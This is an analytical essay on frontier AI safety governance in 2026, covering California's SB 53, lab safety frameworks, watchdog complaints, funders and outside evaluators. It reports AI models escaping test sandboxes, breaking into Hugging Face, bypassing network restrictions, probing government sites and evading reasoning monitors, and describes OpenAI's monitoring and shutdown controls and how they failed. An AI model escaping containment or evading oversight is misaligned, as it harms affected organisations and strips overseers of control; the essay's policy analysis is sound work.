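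The fine itself gives a lab little reason to make its promises vague. If a lab has a 10% chance of missing an exact promise, and the Attorney General has a 50% chance of suing successfully when it does, the expected penalty is at most 0.1 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $50,000. Gallagher reported in early 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, the company takes in the maximum fine of $1 million about every 26 minutes.

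But a lawsuit would also bring bad publicity, take up managers' time and perhaps force the company to hand over internal documents. The lawyers who review a framework will have these problems in mind, while the benefits of an exact promise, such as giving the test team a firm claim on the schedule, go to other people in the company.

Vague commitments carry risk too, because a lab may have to defend its reading of an unclear sentence in public, whereas it could prove that it kept an exact promise. Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains legally unclear what counts as violating one's own framework, so neither kind of commitment lets a lab be certain that it is complying.

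A lab can also escape an exact promise by amending it. SB 53 allows this as long as the lab publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The text doesn't specify whether a weaker version takes effect when the lab adopts it or when the lab publishes it. If it takes effect on adoption, a lab could weaken a promise, release a model the next day, and publish the change and its reasons four weeks later.

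### What labs changed around January 2026

Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025 and cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the practices SB 53 would formalise. On 19 December, 13 days before the law took effect, it published its Frontier Compliance Framework, the thinner legal document that Gallagher criticised, and kept the scaling policy voluntary. Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

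Anthropic explained that its voluntary scaling policy describes what it thinks best practice should be, which may go beyond the law or differ from it. It also had a practical reason for writing two documents, since SB 53 covers cyberattacks and, as Williams and Freund note, the scaling policy had never treated them as a formal category. Neither reason explains why the legal document had to be less exact about biological weapons, which both documents cover.

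In the same announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that labs' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". About two months afterwards, Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause from its voluntary policy. It did so openly and at length, and SB 53 would have required no more than that if the promise had been in the legal document. The law therefore does little to stop a lab from withdrawing a promise, although it makes breaking one harder.

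OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for SB 53 in May 2026, almost five months after the law took effect. The document also serves as the public summary of the framework the company keeps for the EU. Some of the document's promises would be much easier to enforce than others.

| OpenAI's promise | What would prove a breach |
|---|---|
| A model is "not deployed" while its remaining risk is above acceptable levels | Evidence that OpenAI judged the risk unacceptable and released the model anyway |
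| OpenAI estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" | Evidence that using a tier was appropriate and practicable, and that OpenAI didn't |
| It "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" | Nothing, since a company that never asks them has kept this promise |
| It will publish material changes within 30 days | The dates of the change and of its publication |

The promise about publishing a document would be the easiest to enforce. OpenAI is more concrete about what puts a model in each tier for hacking and weapons, but it calls most of its tiers for loss of control "exploratory" and gives none for harmful manipulation.

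Even the concrete tiers can be disputed. One way for a model to reach the top tier for hacking is to be able to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. OpenAI uses the same phrase in its older Preparedness Framework. When its models broke into Hugging Face in July, Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the flaws they exploited were severe enough to count.

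Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller versions of their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But it judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who decides. If lawyers were avoiding exact commitments, one would expect longer frameworks with few firm promises.

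That doesn't prove SB 53 was the reason. In August 2025, before Newsom signed the bill, xAI had already changed "immediately" to "may" in its promise to notify law enforcement. Anthropic said it dropped its pause commitment because of competition, and that commitment was in a document the law didn't cover. The labs were preparing for the EU's Code at the same time, so nobody can isolate the effect of California's penalties.

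### Two complaints against OpenAI

SB 53 had been in force for less than six weeks when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring extra safeguards at that level, in case the model deceived its developers or sabotaged safety research. OpenAI had released the model without them, Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

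OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't do this, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

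SB 53 excuses a false statement that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. A court would therefore have to decide what OpenAI's framework required, regardless of what OpenAI had sincerely meant. The law gives no guidance on how to read an unclear promise. Requiring courts to read unclear promises against the company that wrote them would give labs a reason to be exact and partly offset the advantage of being vague.

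The second complaint came in September 2026 and covered three releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not published a risk tier for any of these releases in the four categories of its new framework. The Midas Project was most concerned about loss of control, which it says the Preparedness Framework doesn't cover.

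OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with legal requirements. It had published assessments of GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older framework, and had rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity.

OpenAI's answer is fairly good for hacking. The "Critical" rating and the new top tier depend on much the same abilities, so a reader can work out roughly where Astra belongs. Loss of control has no older rating to convert to the new tiers. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of every catastrophic risk assessment it conducts on a new model under its framework. OpenAI therefore owed the public a summary if it assessed loss of control; otherwise, it has to explain how skipping the assessment fits with a framework that lists loss of control among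 the risks it currently estimates.

OpenAI could argue that its system card contains such a summary. The card describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model. The company could also argue that assigning a tier wasn't yet "practicable". OpenAI tested Astra but left out an overall judgement, which would have been awkward to write because one sign of the middle tier for loss of control is that a model can reliably evade monitoring of its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor.

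If the Attorney General proved one violation for each release, the penalty would be at most $3 million. In February his office would not say whether it was investigating, and neither complaint is known to have led to a penalty. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the first alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

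### Escaped models that California didn't count as incidents

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself. OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own testing until days later, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. According to a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar break-ins, and Meta's model had reached the internet because of an outside testing company's configuration error.

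California had no power to demand a report on the Hugging Face attack. The state said that it didn't meet SB 53's threshold, as Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Kind of incident | Why the Hugging Face attack doesn't clearly fit |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights or steals them, causing death or injury | The models broke into another company, and nobody was hurt |
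| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | The damage was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls, materially increasing catastrophic risk | It is debatable whether the models deceived OpenAI or raised the risk of a catastrophe |

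Only the last kind can apply before anyone is harmed. The EU's definition of a serious incident has a similar weakness, but it includes serious harm to property.

SB 53 touches on internal testing because it requires a framework to cover the risk that a model will get round oversight while the lab is using it. OpenAI's framework, published two months before the attack, includes the sentence "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." A sandbox is an isolated environment, and restricted egress means limits on what can leave it. The models got out of OpenAI's sandbox, but that alone doesn't show that the company broke its word, because it had promised to take these precautions without guaranteeing that they would work.

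On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major lab to call for changes. OpenAI wants the law to cover models that are still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

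The amendment would be an improvement, because a lab can't monitor its tests without tools and staff, and because the word "could" would cover near misses. But it matches the July attack very closely, so it might not cover a model that escaped and copied itself to a rented server without breaking into anyone's systems. OpenAI was already rewriting its own safety rules, so the amendment might require more of its competitors than of OpenAI.

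Wiener, by contrast, said that Newsom should have signed SB 1047. No one can know whether that bill's audits would have found the weakness in OpenAI's sandbox. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations by mid-November on wider incident reporting, compulsory independent checks and emergency shutdown. New duties could still take a while. Moses explains that Californian bills normally take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent, so an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would apply from January 2028.

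New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's general approach. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, John Bailey finds that all three states built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. He considers compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish and implement frameworks, but it gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of California's usual 15 days, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The shorter deadline favours labs that already monitor their models closely. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed writing the three states' approach into federal law, according to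 the Institute for Security and Technology.

### The Carnegie report and the evidence dilemma

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the most substantial study so far of how California should put the law into practice. The paper argues that because AI changes so quickly, a government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave the public exposed to serious harm. It calls this an evidence dilemma and presents SB 53 as a way out, because the law makes companies produce evidence that legislators can use to write better rules later. Companies choose their own methods and disclose the results, and the government checks what they say.

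They are cautiously favourable about the law's first year. They call the law a "critical first step" and note that risks which were hypothetical when it passed, such as models breaking into outside databases, have since become documented concerns. They want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that could fully automate AI research. They also list choices the state still has to make, including how detailed a framework should be.

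That last choice affects all the others. If labs can satisfy the law with wording such as "may" and "where appropriate", their disclosures will give legislators little to learn from and checkers little to check. Gallagher argues that an auditor who compared Anthropic's conduct with its compliance framework would probably find that the company had complied, because the framework is easy to comply with. Gallagher would prefer an independent body to write the standards, as the Financial Accounting Standards Board does for American companies' accounts. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised on the Carnegie report, has defended SB 53's decision not to prescribe standards, arguing that nobody yet knows which ones are best.

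SB 53 itself also provides little of the verification that "trust but verify" calls for. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, but the law doesn't give it the power to test models, which the EU AI Office has. Experts are moving into these institutions and into the labs. Since working on the Carnegie report, Michael Chen has joined the Office of Emergency Services, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, and Ball has joined OpenAI.

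From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The first report could leave out the Hugging Face attack, the best-known AI safety incident of 2026, because the attack may not meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident. The labs might discuss it in their summaries of risk from internal use, but those summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

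## What funders, investors and the public ask for

The European Commission can fine a lab, and California's Attorney General can take one to court. Funders, investors, insurers and the public can pressure labs in other ways. They also differ from regulators in how soon they want an answer and how clearly they describe the answer they want.

| Who makes the demand | Usual speed | What they tend to be exact about | What the lab stands to lose |
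|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Months or years of notice, then fixed dates | Documents and procedures | Fines, or permission to sell a model |
| Funder | One to three years, with milestones | The work, and what the money may pay for | The next payment |
| Investor | A yearly meeting or a new funding round | Disclosure | Cheap capital |
| Insurer | A yearly renewal | Answers to a questionnaire, sometimes particular precautions | Affordable cover |
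| The public | Days | Often only that the problem must stop | Customers and political goodwill |

Of funders, investors and the public, only funders pay for the staff that the work needs. Suppose a foundation offers a lab $3 million over two years to build tests for models that hide their abilities. It pays half at the start and half once another lab has run the tests on its own model. The lab can hire people immediately, and its policy team can't earn the second payment by writing about the tests. If the foundation asked only for quarterly progress reports, the lab could collect the money while building much less.

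### Grants, shareholder votes and insurance

In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million over three years. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation and later rewrote Anthropic's scaling policy, joined OpenAI's board. The money was for general support, so nobody can trace it to particular staff or tests. A board member can ask about matters that a written report would never cover, but Karnofsky left the board in 2021. By then Microsoft had invested $1 billion, and a $30 million grant would have bought far less influence.

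Two newer schemes mainly fund researchers outside the labs. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million from those companies and several philanthropists. The UK's AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million and grants of up to £1 million. A grant of £1 million can support a university team for years, and such teams may later check the labs' work, but it is too small to change how a company with billions in revenue divides its staff.

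Shareholders have mostly asked for reports. In December 2023 the investment firm Arjuna Capital proposed that Microsoft report on the risks of misinformation from generative AI, and about a fifth of the votes supported it. Such votes are normally advisory in the United States, so Microsoft could have declined to produce the report even if the proposal had passed.

An insurer could ask for more, because it loses money when a precaution fails. Insurers that cover companies against hacking often require particular defences, such as a second step when staff log in. Some insurers have instead tried to avoid covering AI risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that WR Berkley and others had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Such exclusions make AI more expensive to use, but they give labs no guidance on what to improve.

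No frontier lab's money depended on reaching a safety milestone in these cases, so the cases don't show whether such a condition would build capacity. The argument for imposing one is based on how grants work elsewhere.

### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It made an unusually exact promise to give this work 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. No outsider had demanded that figure, but once it was public, outsiders could try to hold OpenAI to it.

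OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites people familiar with the team's work who said it never received the promised compute. According to reports cited by Quartz, the company's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2% of compute, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

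Even with these figures, it is hard to say exactly how far OpenAI fell short. One of Fortune's sources said the company never made clear whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year, for a total of 20%. The first reading would give the team four times as much compute. The promise also covered only compute secured by July 2023, and OpenAI kept buying more. If its total tripled within a year, the team's yearly share of the new total would be 6.7% on the first reading (20% / 3) and 1.7% on the second (5% / 3). OpenAI could then have argued that a team receiving 1.7% was getting everything it had been promised, even if the team's members felt cheated.

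Nobody outside the company could have checked that argument. OpenAI had not agreed to publish the base figure or the amount the team used, and no outside body had the right to ask for them. Only employees knew, and the reports about the missing compute came out only after the team had collapsed. A twice-yearly statement of the GPU-hours the team had requested and received would have exposed the disagreement while the team still existed.

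The promise did produce some research, including a well-known paper the team published in December 2023 on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. But OpenAI lost many of the people. Fortune (2024) named eight researchers who had left by August, including the paper's lead author, Collin Burns, and one of OpenAI's founders, John Schulman. Leike had said when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

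OpenAI has since published one figure for safety compute, which by coincidence is also 20%. In August 2026 it estimated that its new system for monitoring models uses roughly a fifth as much compute as the work it monitors, and it gave no staff numbers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not disclose how much of its total compute it monitors. Monitoring would use about 2% of the total if a tenth of the total goes to monitored work, and about 10% if half does. This compute is also used to watch models, whereas the superalignment team was supposed to find new ways of controlling them.

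### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

Campaigners have tried to make public pressure more exact by grading labs. For its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sent each a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighting the 37 indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades within each of six domains, then averaged the domain scores to get an overall score, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0.

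| Company | Score | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Risk assessment | Returned the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | D- | No |
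| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Not graded | F | F | No |

The five companies that returned the survey took the top five places. Companies that do more safety work may have more to report, but answering also helps a company's grade, because it gives the reviewers more evidence and taking part is itself an indicator. Other indicators give credit for signing the EU's Code and for endorsing a call the institute organised to prohibit superintelligence. In total, five of the ten indicators for information sharing reward a company for signing, endorsing or taking part in something. If the reviewers had weighted all ten equally, those five would make up a twelfth of the overall score, enough to separate companies near a grade boundary.

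Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, partly by answering questions. The institute also credits it with a more detailed safety framework and more internal and external evaluations. That is the best sign in the index of a company changing its practice, although Meta was also preparing for American and European legal deadlines. xAI dropped from fourth to seventh in the first edition for which it did not return the survey. The missing survey explains at most part of the drop, because one reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, including no data on AI research ability, and others criticised the harm its Grok models had reportedly done.

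The index also contains evidence that labs had stopped doing some safety work. No company had run an uplift trial on the flagship model that the institute graded. Anthropic had run these trials, which take more people and time than any other test, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, but it did not run them on the graded flagship, even as its published policies grew. Fast releases may partly explain this. The four highest-ranked companies had also weakened their promises to pause, although the institute had begun grading them publicly before some of those changes.

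Mistral had signed the EU's Code but had no public safety framework when the institute graded it. The company may have sent one to the AI Office in confidence, and it did not return the survey, so its F doesn't prove that it has no evaluation team. But after ten months of legal duties, Mistral had given outsiders almost nothing to judge.

Some survey answers were useful in themselves. OpenAI disclosed that its employees had used its model widely before outside testing finished. The institute recommended assessing the risks of internal use beforehand, and by November OpenAI had begun doing so. But in the meantime its models had broken into Hugging Face, which was a far stronger reason to change than a grade of C.

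The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and has too little information to assess how much they spend on protecting model weights. Most of its recommendations concern policies, thresholds and who has authority. Only its recommendations for xAI explicitly call for building a safety team, because the institute found no evidence that the company had a meaningful one.

### OpenAI's first pause

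After an accident, public pressure comes faster and is usually much less exact. The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 also affected four other services (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Politicians and experts told labs to slow down and build better safeguards, but they did not agree on which safeguards would be enough. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wanted governments to immediately stop the creation of superhuman autonomous systems, so nothing OpenAI could do on its own would have satisfied him. He told Axios that a temporary pause by one company was not enough (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

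OpenAI therefore chose its own response, which it described on 18 August 2026 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It also tightened the isolation of systems that run code written by models and extended monitoring to many more of them. Before the attack, it had mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and had left some training with tools unmonitored.

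In the new monitors, small detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which can page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

OpenAI reported that these changes substantially delayed its research. Many jobs involving its Astra model stayed paused until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI gave priority to safety researchers' jobs, so the pause had evidently held up some of their work too.

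Public pressure probably doesn't account for all of OpenAI's decision to slow down. Besides the attack, the company cited early evidence that Astra might cross the highest hacking threshold in its own framework.

### The second pause and a known failure

On 20 September an OpenAI model in training bypassed its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot while trying to answer a research question. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). An automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

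OpenAI's published procedure was only a month old. Detection had worked well, but under the 30-minute rule staff should have paused the run about two hours earlier unless they had cleared the alert. The August measures had given OpenAI the ability to notice trouble but, at least in this case, a much weaker ability to act on it, and a reader of the August post could not have known that.

OpenAI stopped the affected run and later widened the pause to all training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company announced the wider pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. The timing suggests that publicity played a part, though five days is also a reasonable time to investigate a security failure.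 The federal government did not require the pause, and President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

OpenAI's incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), named the assumptions behind the company's safety case, a structured argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would detect it if it did. The model did reach the internet and the monitors detected it, but the run continued, which neither assumption covered. A document this specific is useful because engineers can compare it with events and see what it left out.

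The report also said that before restarting, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and carry out more red-teaming. An engineer can check the first condition by trying to repeat the escape. The second required only that the company do the tests, without specifying what results would be good enough. OpenAI ended the pause on 1 October.

### Halting a model in 35 seconds

The failed shutdown gave OpenAI a much more definite target than its critics had given it. On 9 November, 50 days after the escape, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that tracks every job in which a model produces output on its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the model's output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself breaks down.

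The 35 seconds begin only when a person orders the job stopped or an automatic rule triggers a stop. If Control Room had existed on 20 September, and staff had given the order as soon as they acknowledged the alert, the run would have ended less than 19 minutes after the escape instead of nearly three hours after it. If they had spent an hour discussing the alert, Control Room would have saved much less time. Halting a model also can't recall data it has already sent or stop a program it has started on somebody else's server.

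OpenAI described the rest of its new measures on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the company now trains models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to break out of their test environments. If a research model reaches the internet, the system automatically pauses the job. A model and its safeguards must pass one review before employees can use the model and another before the public can.

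These measures do well on most of the tests for capacity. OpenAI changed decisions that mattered to it. It stopped training twice, abandoned the run in which the model had escaped and planned to retrain that model from scratch, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra until it met the company's safety standards. The monitoring, the isolated systems and Control Room remain in use, and engineers can apply them to the next model. By contrast, OpenAI (2026) had promised isolated test environments in its Frontier Governance Framework in May, but strengthened them only after its models had escaped.

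The safety cases are less advanced. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", and OpenAI was still writing the framework for them when it resumed training three days later. A safety case could easily become paperwork if its writers start from the conclusion that training should continue. The September report suggests preventing this by listing each assumption and having somebody try to break it before the run begins.

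It is harder to tell how much of this OpenAI would have done without outside pressure. By November it faced a Senate investigation and requests for information from the European Commission, and California had sued over at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped from test environments. The state wants a court to order safeguards, which could turn OpenAI's voluntary measures into legal duties.

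A known failure is also unusually easy to fix. Engineers could see which restriction the model had got round and which shutdown had not worked, and they could test the repair the same day. They can't work back in this way from a biological attack that hasn't happened or a deception nobody has noticed. Public pressure after an accident is therefore likely to lead labs to build defences against that accident first, just as Anthropic's staff concentrated on one kind of theft when their policy emphasised it.

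An outsider could check the 35-second figure fairly easily by picking a running job without warning, ordering a halt and timing how long the job takes to stop. Checking whether OpenAI's models tried hard enough to escape would take more skill and much more access. OpenAI began offering such access to four outside groups in November, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

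## Who checks the answers: regulators, outside evaluators and automated reporting

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. What those evaluators can see and publish affects how a lab does its own testing, because a lab has more reason to test properly if someone would notice that it hadn't.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose a real test costs a lab 10 units, and a document that only describes testing costs 2. If a checker exposes the document as empty, the lab loses another 40 through fines, bad publicity and delays. Let p be the chance of that happening. The lab's expected costs are

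real test: 10

document only: 2 + 40p

The document is cheaper than the test when 2 + 40p is less than 10, or when p is below 20%. If legislators doubled the penalty, that threshold would fall to 10%. Cutting the cost of a test from 10 units to 5 would also help, lowering the threshold to 7.5% under the original penalty.

Checkers also make mistakes. If f is the chance that a checker wrongly rejects a real test, the real test costs 10 + 40f and is cheaper than the document only if p exceeds f by more than 20 percentage points. If a reviewer can't tell a sound evaluation from a well-described one and rejects a third of all reports more or less at random, p and f are equal, and the document is 8 units cheaper however large the penalty.

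Few managers would reason this coldly, and many people at labs want to know whether their model is dangerous. But a manager who is short of time and deciding whether to run a test for another three weeks is more likely to stop early if nobody outside the lab could tell.

### What a checker needs

To tell a real test from a good description of one, a checker needs:

- the skill to recognise, for example, that a low score came from a badly configured test
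- access to the transcripts, the test code and the model itself
- enough time to explore, since testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months
- independence from the lab
- freedom to publish, because a lab has less to fear from a finding that stays private.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they are evaluating or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to achieve fully, because an evaluator who works inside a lab relies on it for a desk, a computer and continued access.

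### What the evaluators may see and publish

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much the terms can vary within a few months, even for the same evaluator and lab. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days. It ran a few tests but relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, and METR then approved the final text.

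METR also reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report that covers misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the internal version of the report and that Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But readers who see only the reviews a company allowed can't know whether it blocked others.

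On 15 October Anthropic announced much better terms. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR employees now have access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff, with company equipment and workspace, and can publish without Anthropic's veto. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive information.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that his company would also give outside evaluators employee-level access. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, on narrower terms than Altman had promised.

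| Checker | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
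| METR at OpenAI | Records and checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| UK AI Security Institute | Whatever a lab offers before release | Nothing to publish if the lab withholds the model |

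OpenAI can also ask its four assessors to delay publication.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of these agreements and states that the lab's access is not "employee-like". Transluce, a non-profit research lab, takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve each person it sends. If OpenAI refuses a request for information, Transluce can report the refusal and how it affected the conclusions. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

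The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. The model that escaped in September 2026 was still in training, so under similar terms Transluce could have studied such a model and reported its findings to the committee, but not to the public.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a team had skipped a test, for example, Apollo would need to find a record of the omission or persuade OpenAI to confirm it. This rule protects OpenAI from mistakes and gossip, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence it may least want to confirm. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can at least tell readers that it declined.

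Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Improving a lab's tools can build capacity, but it is not the same as checking whether the lab's claims are true.

Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily agreed to any of this, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's promise. Many safety researchers were more critical and told reporters that the programme fell far short, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

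By 4 December Apollo was in a public dispute with OpenAI about access. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Apollo had planned to assess whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether anyone would detect the reasoning behind it. If Meinke is right about the scope, most of these questions will be very hard to answer.

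The public learned about the disagreement less than three weeks after the pilot was announced. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research had called its right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. Under a stricter confidentiality clause, Apollo might have had to stay silent or withdraw.

Government institutes can be more independent than an evaluator the lab has chosen, but most of their early access is voluntary. Anthropic gave METR early access to Mythos 5.1 but not the UK's AI Security Institute, so the model was tested by an outside evaluator, but one that Anthropic chose. An evaluator that depends on invitations also has a reason to stay on good terms with the lab. The EU AI Office can legally require a lab to let it evaluate a model. Hungary has proposed going further by putting EU safety teams inside frontier labs, as Martino Lena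 notes.

### METR's check of two Anthropic risk reports

In its risk reports, Anthropic assesses whether AI could speed up AI research so much that safety work can't keep pace. METR has reviewed this part of two reports, and both times it found problems that were not apparent from the company's overall conclusion.

In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It judged the model's abilities mainly from a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and people often misjudge how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

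METR wrote that, from the report alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. Anthropic had probably reached the right answer, but on inadequate evidence. A regulator that checked only the conclusion would have had no reason to object, and Anthropic would have had less reason to improve the survey before a more capable model made the question urgent.

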